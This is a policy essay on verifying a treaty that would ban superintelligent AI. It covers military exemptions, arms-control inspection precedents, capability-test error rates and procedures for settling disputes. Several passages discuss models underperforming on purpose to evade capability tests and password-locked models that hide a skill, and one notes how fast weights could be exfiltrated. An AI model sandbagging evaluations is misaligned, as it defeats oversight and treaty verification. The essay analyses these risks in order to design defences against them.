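Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but left these words unchanged; they appear both in the older text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, and in the amended text in *Article 2 Scope*.

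According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the Act's military exemption rests on the EU's founding treaty, the special character of defence policy, and the public international law that already governs this area. The EU therefore left limits on military AI to international law, which would include a treaty on superintelligence.

The same recital covers a civilian system that an army or intelligence agency later adopts. Military use of such a system falls outside the Act "with or without modification", according to the text that the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces. The same program can therefore be subject to the Act in a hospital and exempt from it in an intelligence agency. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog point out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to distinguish from public security, which is not. An agency that tracks terrorists could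 claim to be doing either.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 human rights treaty, has a similar gap. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these still comply with international law. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 but limited it to non-military matters, so negotiators could ask it what commercial models can do, but not military ones.

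None of these instruments is an arms control agreement, so they are weak evidence of what governments would accept in one. Still, an exemption seems to be the default, and drafters who borrow standard wording will probably include it.

### One model, two labels

A military exemption does limited harm to a product law like the AI Act, which still protects people such as patients and job applicants from faulty systems even if an army uses the same systems without oversight. But a capability ban is meant to prevent any model above a certain level from existing, so a single exempt model could defeat it.

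The exemption depends on a model's purpose, which its owner can change in an afternoon without changing what the model can do.

Suppose a treaty prohibits models with a time horizon of 32 hours or more, as in the earlier example. A company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors measure its time horizon at 14 hours, and the company puts it on sale. The company also gives a copy of the weights to the defence ministry, which runs it on a classified network. This kind of arrangement already exists. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse fewer requests involving classified material.

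Exempting the ministry's copy makes little difference while it is identical to the commercial one, because inspectors have already tested those weights. But the ministry then trains its copy on intelligence reports and simulated operations, and the time horizon rises to 40 hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100 chips need about 12 days for 10²⁴ FLOP, so extra training worth a tenth of the original would take little more than a day. Inspectors who return the next month test the commercial version, measure 14 hours again and accurately report that the company is complying with the treaty, even though the country now has a prohibited model.

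The government could also reclassify a project as military during training. Suppose the company's next model reaches 30 hours at its sixth checkpoint, and everyone expects the seventh to exceed the limit. If the government then takes over the project and declares it a defence programme, inspectors lose access when they have the most reason to look. The company might still benefit, because the classified model could write code and training problems for the company's next lawful product.

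The word "exclusively" would not close this loophole, since the government can reserve the new model for military use. A better rule would give inspectors rights over the training run and every model derived from it. A declared model would then stay open to inspection whatever its owner later called it. The rule would not catch a model that a ministry had trained in secret from the start, but a state that wanted to cheat would have to train a new model from scratch, on chips that inspectors might be monitoring.

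The same rule should apply to research. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and a treaty with that exception would leave out every unreleased model.

### The case for keeping inspectors out

Governments have serious reasons to refuse inspection of these systems. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, so inspectors who question a model trained on intelligence reports might learn how an agency intercepts messages or obtain the names of agents, who could then be killed. Missile inspections carried no comparable risk, because looking at a missile does not reveal the files its designers worked from.

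The test results are also sensitive. A treaty that limits how well models can hack or plan military operations would require inspectors to measure abilities that armed forces particularly want to hide. If China learned that an American military model was poor at finding weaknesses in a certain kind of network, it would know which of its own networks to worry about less.

Some officials would argue that they need exempt models to enforce the ban. The MIRI draft allows states, as a last resort, to use cyber operations and military force against a project that is building superintelligence. A state with only lawful models might fail to stop a violator with a stronger one.

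Perhaps the best argument for an exemption is that the United States and China may reject any treaty that opens their military systems to inspection, while a treaty limited to companies would still restrain most frontier development. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. If that is still true, an exemption would leave little uninspected at first and might persuade the two most important countries to sign.

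Exempting military laboratories would draw money, chips and researchers into them, because they would be the only lawful place to build prohibited models. Scher and colleagues argue that "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". If nobody knows how to control such a system, an army's version is as dangerous as a company's, and secrecy leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. A government confident that it could control its own superintelligence should still fear its rival's. It might want to be the only one with an exemption, but the rival would demand the same.

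The enforcement argument fails for a similar reason, since each government would describe its exempt projects as protection against the other's. The danger to intelligence agents and methods is harder to dismiss. It justifies strict limits on what inspectors may ask and take away, but not a complete exemption, because inspectors only need to establish that a model is below the capability limit.

Most military software would probably not need a capability test. Programs that recognise vehicles in drone footage or schedule aircraft repairs are narrow and often small, and many would fall below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. The dispute is mainly about a few large, general models.

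### What inspectors saw at nuclear and chemical sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but all five have offered some of their nuclear facilities for inspection. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States excludes activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA may choose among the remaining facilities and usually picks very few.

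These inspections reveal almost nothing about the weapons programmes. That is tolerable in a treaty that accepts five nuclear arsenals and is meant to prevent others, but a ban on superintelligence cannot exempt any project.

Countries without nuclear weapons must place their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, but they may withdraw some of it to fuel submarines. The state has to report the amount and composition of the material and promise not to make weapons from it. The IAEA has no right to classified information about the submarine, and its safeguards resume only when the material returns to peaceful use. No country used this provision for half a century, but Australia and Brazil have since opened talks with the IAEA about using it. Some submarine reactors run for about 30 years without refuelling, so inspectors might not see the fuel for that long.

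Nuclear accounting can still work despite this gap because nuclear material cannot be copied. Inspectors know how much fuel went out and can estimate how much should come back, and fuel inside a reactor cannot be in a bomb at the same time. AI weights cannot be checked this way, because a ministry can copy them, return the original unchanged and continue training the copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes further by allowing inspections inside military sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection but may manage the inspectors' access. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also let the inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of opening every one. Wherever it withholds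 full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means. These rules are promising but little tested, since no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

The United States and the Soviet Union had more practice inspecting each other's weapons. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, let each side inspect at short notice and station inspectors permanently at certain plants, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. At missile bases, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. START I also required each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to play the recordings. Scher and colleagues consider this data-sharing a particularly relevant precedent for AI evaluations.

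| Arrangement | What inspectors could see | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offers by nuclear-weapon states | Facilities that the state offered and the IAEA chose | Weapons plants and other sites important to national security |
| Submarine fuel | Amount and composition of the fuel as it leaves and returns | The reactor, and the fuel while it is in use |
| Managed access under the CWC | Rooms and samples needed to settle a specific suspicion | Covered equipment, papers, computers and unrelated chemicals |
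| START I | Missiles, the number of warheads and flight-test data | The design of the warheads |

START I and the CWC made military inspections acceptable by limiting them to narrow questions, such as how many warheads a missile carries or whether a sample contains a nerve agent. Inspectors can count warheads even when they are covered, but if part of an AI model is hidden, it is much harder to learn what the model can do, because the result depends on how freely testers can work with it.

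### What the treaty drafts say

The MIRI draft does not exempt military or classified models. It requires governments as well as companies to report training runs. The notes list classified data among the sensitive material inspectors may encounter in training data. If a state refuses to show inspectors enough of the training data, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) may reject the run.

Read literally, the draft would require a Chinese official to be present in an American military data centre and approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP.

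The article on monitoring chips makes more allowance for sensitive facilities, which may have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want their data centres exempt from monitoring, but reply that someone must still check that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work. They concede that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair. The draft does not explain how reduced access fits with the requirement that inspectors be physically present before training starts.

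If the CTB cannot establish how a facility is using its AI chips, the facility must switch them off. This rule has no military exception either. But the United States or China could veto an order to switch off its own military chips.

The drafters would also have to change who sees the results. Because the CTB must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, both superpowers would see the results of a test on a French military model, and China would see the results of a test on an American one. Inspectors who visit suspected sites may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but that safeguard does not cover ordinary tests.

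The article on training in the ISIA draft from If Anyone Builds It also covers governments' own runs and makes no exception for their armed forces. A defence ministry might prefer this version because it has stricter confidentiality and doesn't require any rival to approve a run.

Other proposals are less demanding. Trager's certification plan excludes military AI. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would ideally have no such exemption, which leaves room for one.

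### Four ways to treat classified models

Suppose the defence ministry in the earlier example keeps its 40-hour model on a classified network. The inspectorate's chance of finding out about the model depends on which of four designs the treaty uses.

| Design | Assurance gained | Secrets exposed | Incentive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | None, beyond what foreign intelligence can discover | None through inspection | Highest, since building the model would be lawful |
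| Declaration without testing | Low | The model's existence, purpose, claimed abilities and perhaps location | High, unless spies or whistleblowers can expose a false declaration |
| Managed access by approved inspectors | Moderate to high, if they can test the model properly | The test result, and some of what inspectors see on site | Moderate to low |
| Testing by rivals only | High for the two rivals, little for anyone else | The most, and to the most dangerous recipient | Low while both sides allow tests, high once either stops |

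Under a full exemption, inspectors would learn nothing about a military or intelligence model, and the government would not need to hide it from them. Other states would have to rely on intelligence or defectors. The Soviet Union's germ weapons programme is a discouraging precedent because, as Wasil and colleagues recount, it stayed hidden until defectors exposed it. With AI, each government would probably assume that its rival had an exempt project and start one of its own.

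Under a system of declaration without testing, each state would tell the others, in confidence, that it had a classified model and what the model could do. The staged plan in the MIRI draft includes annual disclosures of this kind, which would also cover hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. START I is a military precedent, since the two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

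The ministry could declare 25 hours instead of 40, and no inspector could contradict it. The declaration would still have some value, because it would give foreign intelligence agencies a specific claim to check and make a lie more embarrassing if it were later discovered. If the state also deposited a hash of the weights, it could show later which model it had declared, but not that it had declared the model's ability accurately. In the earlier numerical example, written declarations fell far short of the detection rate needed to deter cheating.

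A country also has good reason to keep secret the locations of the data centres that run its best military models, because an enemy could use a list of them to choose targets.

**Managed access.** Under this design, inspectors would test the classified model itself, but the host would control what else they saw. The ministry would first move the model to a building used for nothing else. The MIRI draft calls for states to avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated computers, and START I similarly barred states from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. Moving the model would help most at a site like the laboratory in the earlier example, which shared its grounds with weapons work.

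The ministry would also disconnect the model from its intelligence databases, and the inspectors would confirm the hash of the weights. They would then run secret tasks on neutral subjects, such as a long software project or an attack on an invented network. A security officer could block a task that might draw out classified training data, but would have to accept another that tested the same ability. Inspectors could read the transcripts in the building and take away only the agreed result.

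A ministry could abuse the right to block questions, and a model trained on secrets might reveal some of them even when answering unrelated questions. Testing the model before and after the ministry adds its intelligence data would partly solve these problems. Inspectors could test the first version freely, then use restricted tests to check whether the second is much more capable. They would need to confirm how much training took place in between, because a model that improved only slightly on neutral tasks could have improved more at the military skills they were not allowed to test.

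Under the MIRI draft, both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors. A treaty could extend this rule to routine tests of classified models. If inspectors needed security clearance only from the host, a rival would suspect the host of choosing people who were easy to fool. But mutual approval also lets either side reject the most capable inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement formally allowed. A treaty could limit how many inspectors each state may reject and suspend model training at any site that has no accepted inspectors.

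If this arrangement had a 65% chance of catching a violation at that shared site and revealed secrets worth 9 units to the rival, it would meet both requirements in the earlier example. None of the ordinary forms of inspection in that example met both. Nobody has tried this arrangement on a classified AI model between rival states, so it is unknown whether real inspectors could achieve similar results.

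The United States and China could instead test each other's classified models without an international body. Each would trust its own testers, choose its own tasks and have strong reason to search hard for hidden capabilities, so the ministry would struggle to pass off its 40-hour model as a 25-hour one.

Inspection would also expose a military model to the people the state most wants to keep away from it. American testers good enough to find a hidden ability in a Chinese military model would learn a great deal about how China might use it. Rivals accepted inspections under START I, but those inspectors mostly counted objects. Engineers who spent weeks trying to get the best performance out of a classified system would see far more.

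Reciprocity can also end quickly. Under New START, the successor to START I, Russia stopped allowing American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. A missile force takes years to expand, so the loss of inspections was not immediately decisive, but a state with 1,000 H100 chips could complete a prohibited training run in less than two weeks.

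Countries outside the arrangement would have to trust what the United States and China reported. They could not tell whether the tests had found no prohibited model, or whether the two governments had each found one and agreed to say nothing. Other states' classified models would not be tested.

Managed access looks like the best of the four designs for a ban because only it could give third countries evidence about classified models without handing those models to a rival. Mutual approval would also allow American and Chinese inspectors to take part. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept transparency in proportion to the risks they perceive, so governments will probably resist even managed access unless they fear superintelligence more than inspection.

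States could find out how much managed access would expose before committing to it. In the late 1980s, while negotiators were still drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at its own military sites to learn what it could safely show. A defence ministry could likewise rehearse an inspection of an outdated classified model, with a team of security-cleared citizens playing the foreign inspectors.

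## Who decides when a capability finding is disputed?

Suppose inspectors test a government's best model under managed access and report a time horizon of 36 hours, four hours above the treaty limit. The government might dispute the facts by saying that a bug in the scoring software inflated a true result of 29 hours. It might accept the score but dispute the inference, because success on 36-hour software tasks doesn't prove that a model can automate AI research. Or it might accept both the score and the inference but dispute the law, because the inspectors tested a checkpoint and it reads the treaty limit as applying only to finished models.

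Different kinds of dispute need different people to settle them. Testers can find a scoring error by reading the logs and rerunning the test. Whether a score shows a dangerous ability is a scientific judgement, and honest experts may disagree. The meaning of a treaty is a matter for governments or a court. If one political body decides everything, a state with enough votes can win a dispute even when the evidence is against it.

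### How large were the Soviet tests?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about a numerical limit that both accepted. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, from March 1976. Neither country ratified it for many years, but both said they would respect the cap. The number left little room for argument about wording, so they argued about how to measure the size of the tests.

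The United States had no instruments at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so it estimated each explosion's yield from seismic waves recorded far away. The usual formula is

m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known size. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old and cold and lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units.

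That small difference has a large effect because the scale is logarithmic. If b is 0.75 and the difference is 0.35, using the Nevada constants overstates a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at about 440 kilotons.

American seismologists agreed that the estimates needed a correction but disagreed about its size, and the government used a smaller correction than many of them recommended. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. The CIA reportedly changed its method in 1986 and cut its estimates by about a fifth, but the administration kept making the charge. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

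Even the right correction would have left some doubt. Seismic estimates were accurate to within about a factor of two, so if a state always tested exactly at the limit, about half its tests would appear to exceed it. The negotiators had foreseen part of this problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An undisputed yield of 160 kilotons would therefore not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

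Under the original protocol, the two countries were to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on calibration explosions only after ratifying the treaty. Washington delayed ratification partly because it doubted it could verify the limit, so it did not receive the data that would have helped with verification.

A joint experiment helped break the deadlock. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could calculate the yield from how fast this happened, without assuming anything about the rock hundreds of kilometres away. Each side could then compare the seismic signal with a yield it had measured itself.

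In June 1990, the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed this kind of on-site measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it entered into force in December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October.

AI inspectors could easily make the Nevada mistake. A harness that American testers have tuned on American models may suit Chinese models badly and so understate their abilities, and a Chinese harness could do the same to American models. As a counterpart to the 1988 experiment, each country could test an outdated model from the other, one whose abilities its developer already knows well, and the two could compare results before any live dispute. They would have to repeat the exercise often because, unlike the rock under Kazakhstan,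 models change, and a calibration based on last year's may not fit this year's.

### How often would a positive finding be right?

Suppose an inspectorate tests 50 declared models, one of which exceeds the capability limit. Its test catches a model over the limit 80% of the time and wrongly flags a lawful one 5% of the time. On average, the inspectors will correctly flag 0.8 models and wrongly flag 49 × 0.05 = 2.45, so only about 25% of their positive findings (0.8 out of 3.25) will be correct. A government that disputed a positive finding would usually be right, even though the test clears 95% of lawful models.

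The inspectorate can do much better by repeating the test, as long as the repeat makes its errors independently of the first.

| Rule for a finding | Chance of catching the prohibited model | Lawful models wrongly flagged | Share of findings that are true | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 80% | 2.45 | 25% | 50 |
| Two positives out of two | 64% | 0.12 | 84% | about 53 |
| Two positives out of three | 90% | 0.36 | 72% | about 105 |

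Requiring a second positive raises the share of true findings to 84%, and it adds little testing because inspectors retest only the few models that failed the first time. But inspectors now miss the prohibited model 36% of the time instead of 20%. Under the last rule, inspectors test every model twice and use a third test to break any tie. This yields a higher share of true findings than a single test and misses the prohibited model less often, but takes about twice as much testing. For a ban meant to stop even one dangerous model, the extra testing seems justified, at least for models near the limit.

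The reason for testing a model affects how much the result means. If a whistleblower's evidence already suggests a 50% chance that a model is over the limit, a single positive on the same test will be right 94% of the time. A council weighing a disputed finding should therefore consider why the inspectors chose that model as well as its score.

Flaws shared by both tests remove much of this improvement. A bug that leaks the answers in one team's test will also leak them in the next team's test if it uses the same tasks. If a false alarm has a 20% chance of recurring in the second test, instead of 5%, the share of true findings under the two-positive rule falls from 84% to 57%. If the chance is 50%, the share falls to 34%, which is little better than not retesting.

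Several laboratories may also all miss the same ability if a model underperforms on purpose. Scher and Thiergart want evaluators to show that their tests would work even if the developer or the model tried to lower the scores, but they warn that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. A rival might then have a reasonable objection to a low score that no number of retests could answer.

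### Pairing laboratories and fixing the rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the inspected site. Laboratories must pass proficiency tests to be designated, and the OPCW updates the list after each round of tests, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

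An AI inspectorate could test its laboratories in a similar way, using models whose abilities it already knows. Researchers have trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. An inspectorate could send a laboratory such a model without the password and see whether the testers discover the skill. It could also send harmless models and count the false alarms. After enough rounds, it could replace the 80% and 5% assumed above with measured error rates, and both sides in a dispute could argue from the same figures.

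The two laboratories should share as little as possible beyond the model's hash, which they need to confirm that they are testing the same weights. They should use different tasks and separately written harnesses, and neither should see the other's results until both have finished. The inspectorate could mix in control models so that the testers don't know which model is in dispute. This would be hard with a famous model that has a recognisable style, but it might work for an unreleased checkpoint.

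Governments might prefer to choose one laboratory each and have a third decide if the two results conflict. This resembles the last rule in the table, but if each laboratory reliably favours the government that chose it, the first two results cancel out and the third test alone decides the dispute. Drawing both laboratories by lot from the approved list is safer. Observers from each government could watch the tests, much as Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could watch a developer's own evaluations.

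Staffing a second laboratory would be expensive. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the laboratories recruit from the same few companies, their staff may also share blind spots.

The treaty should limit retests as well as fix the scoring rule in advance. If a developer can demand new tests until its model passes, a prohibited model has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. If inspectors can keep testing until a model fails, a lawful model has a 23% chance of failing within five.

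The drawback of fixed rules is that testers may discover a better prompt or tool the week after governments agree on the protocol. The treaty could fix the tasks, scoring, computing budget and number of attempts, but let testers improve their prompts and tools until the official run begins. If a new method lets the model complete the tasks without cheating, the result should count, and the developer should be able to watch someone reproduce it.

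### Who can block an inspection under the MIRI draft?

Retests help only if inspectors have access to the model. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of a violation notifies that government, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened its ten-day deadline because AI develops faster. Five days is long enough to hand over records but too short for a new measurement, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model properly.

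An accuser that isn't satisfied with the answer can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council may tell the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) to collect more documents and hold closed technical sessions. The Council may also call a challenge inspection under Article X if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

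Those searches might stop a lorry full of chips, but a terabyte of weights can leave over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. The draft also allows surveillance of the site, and drafters would need to make clear that this includes its network connections.

These deadlines apply only to the accused state, not to the Council, where the United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection. The draft does not require a member to stand aside when the complaint concerns its own conduct, so either country could block an inspection of itself or of a friendly state. It could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement, and without that finding the Council cannot require extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

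Article X also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory. The cap would protect a country like France from harassment, but the United States and China hardly need it, because each can already refuse every inspection.

Blocking the Council would not necessarily protect the accused state. Article XII allows another state to use cyber operations or military force as a last resort if it has "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, even without a finding from the Council. If China vetoed an inspection of one of its laboratories, the United States might treat the veto as part of its evidence and attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States could block any ruling that it had acted wrongly.

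Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, and they accept that no agreement can restrain a state that believes its security is at stake. But a government has little reason to wait for a ruling that its opponent can prevent. I think this is the most dangerous gap in the draft, because it turns a disagreement about a test into a choice between doing nothing and using force.

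Consensus can work between rivals who want to keep a treaty. The joint commission under START I also needed both sides' agreement and met in private. Wasil and colleagues report that the two countries resolved their START I disputes through the commission and ordinary diplomacy. New START had a similar commission, but by January 2023 it had not met since October 2021, and the United States was formally accusing Russia of non-compliance.

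Article XI also gives a government or company no clear way to challenge the CTB's measurement of its model. It is written for complaints by one government about another. Countries without a veto would need the draft to add an appeal procedure.

### A stronger power that nobody has used

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead by default. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected takes part in the vote.

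The Council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote against the inspection to stop it, and no great power could do that alone. If both disputing states sat on the Council, those 31 votes would have to come from the other 39 members, so nine abstentions would be enough to let the inspection proceed.

The convention also separates fact-finding from judgment. The inspectors report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost. Both states may take part in this review, and the other members can submit their views.

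This is a much better model for an AI treaty than Article X of the MIRI draft, but its record is discouraging. OPCW reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection or the convention's formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments have instead asked for ad hoc missions, which have gone to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Only member states, not the organisation's staff, can start an investigation, as OPCW (2025) reminded its Executive Council that October.

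States do use the milder procedure for clarification. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom submitted a joint request, and Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit. The reply evidently did not end the argument. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France wrote again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, which is when a state with unresolved doubts may ask for a special session of all the members.

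Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused because governments hold back from requesting them when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The idea is attractive because the main suspects under an AI treaty would be great powers themselves. But an automatic trigger would also produce false alarms, and the governments that set its sensitivity could set it so low that it never went off.

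### What happened when North Korea refused

The IAEA has pressed a demand for compulsory access much further. North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992 and told inspectors that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign in 1990. By July, the inspectors' samples of plutonium and waste didn't match that account or each other, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Some of these discrepancies remained unresolved, although the IAEA has pointed out that discrepancies in a first declaration are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up.

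North Korea might have hidden plutonium, but the inspectors could not tell from the mismatch whether the amount was grams or kilograms. Waste from the process could have shown how much it had separated, and two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre looked like waste stores. The United States supplied satellite images, and according to a history on a United Nations website, North Korea had planted trees to disguise the buildings. When IAEA officials visited one of the sites in September 1992, they saw only what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, and they later learned that it had an underground level.

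North Korea refused another visit, arguing that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that a military label could not exempt a site it had reason to think relevant, and that its doubts had first come from its own samples. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond the routine sites. According to an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, the IAEA's staff took the case to its Board of Governors because they wanted political support.

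The Board backed the demand on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the demand, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA's Board found that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone into weapons. The Board did not claim to know that North Korea had hidden plutonium. An AI inspectorate should be able to reach the same kind of verdict. If a government blocks a retest, the inspectorate could report that it cannot verify compliance, without having to prove that the government's model exceeds the limit. The treaty could attach consequences to that finding.

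Even after the verdict, the inspectors did not get into the buildings. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but allowed only limited monitoring. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its main reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from reconstructing the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the programme, but the freeze collapsed in 2002. The IAEA concluded that it had never been able to verify the original declaration.

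A government can destroy evidence about an AI model by deleting a checkpoint and its training logs, which is easier than removing the fuel from a reactor, as North Korea did. Inspectors should therefore secure a sealed copy of the model's weights as soon as a dispute begins.

### How a company can contest a finding in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has a working procedure for disputes about whether a model is dangerous, though these are between a company and a regulator, not two states. Models above the Act's compute threshold count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

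The developer of a model above the threshold may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks. The developer must substantiate this argument, which is hard because it means proving a negative. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands.

The Commission itself can also designate a model, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's benchmark results, compute and number of users. A developer that objects may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not provide for an independent laboratory to repeat the tests.

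The developer also has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and it can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got its facts right and reasoned properly from them, but they generally leave it some discretion on complex technical questions. They do not rerun the evaluation. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

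No court appears to have ruled on such a designation yet, but a case under another EU law suggests how a court might rule. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2023 the Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando, which had about 83 million. Zalando argued that only around 31 million should count, because the rest had not seen products from outside sellers. The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which of its users had seen such products.

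That case took more than two years, far too long for a dispute about a model that could be obsolete within a year. The system would also be hard to copy because a company in the European market has to obey the court, whereas the International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general compulsory jurisdiction. For those two, negotiators could probably hope for at most a standing panel of arbitrators with a deadline of a few weeks. The panel could decide questions of law and leave the measurements to the laboratories.

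### Who has to prove what, and what happens to the model meanwhile?

Neither side should carry the whole burden of proof. A state that must prove its model lacks an ability will nearly always fail, because someone might still discover a better prompt. But if the inspectorate must prove that the model has the ability, the state can avoid a finding by interfering with the tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a middle course by requiring the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. An AI treaty could make the state responsible for providing access, records and an unaltered copy of the weights, and the inspectorate responsible for producing a positive result that a second laboratory can reproduce. To dispute that result, the state would then have to identify a specific flaw in the test.

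More severe responses should also require stronger evidence. Under the steps Baker and colleagues set out for ambiguous findings, inspectors can first focus on the suspicious organisation or facility and take random samples more often, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A pause on the state's declared computing would give assurance that no violation was continuing there, but it could be very costly. Daley adds that the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which is much easier before either is accused.

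Suspending one model is a smaller step than pausing all of a country's computing, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence. With the error rates above, a rule that suspended every model after one positive test would suspend about three lawful models for each prohibited one. The rule would still be worthwhile if leaving a prohibited model in use during the review would do more than three times as much harm as suspending a lawful one. Anyone who fears superintelligence enough to ban it will think this condition is easily met, but a developer that loses a month of sales to a false alarm will disagree. The treaty should therefore compensate developers whose models are cleared by a retest.

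A suspension would have to stop further training and internal use as well as sales, because a company could otherwise use the disputed model to help build the next one. The state should not delete the weights, because they are the main evidence in its defence. It could encrypt them and split the key with the inspectorate, and inspectors could monitor the chips the company would be most likely to use to run another copy.

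The suspension also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. If the model goes back into use after 30 days, the accused state has a reason to delay the retest, but if the suspension continues until everyone agrees, the accuser can keep a rival's best model out of use indefinitely. A fairer rule would release the model after 30 days, counting only days on which the laboratories had full access.
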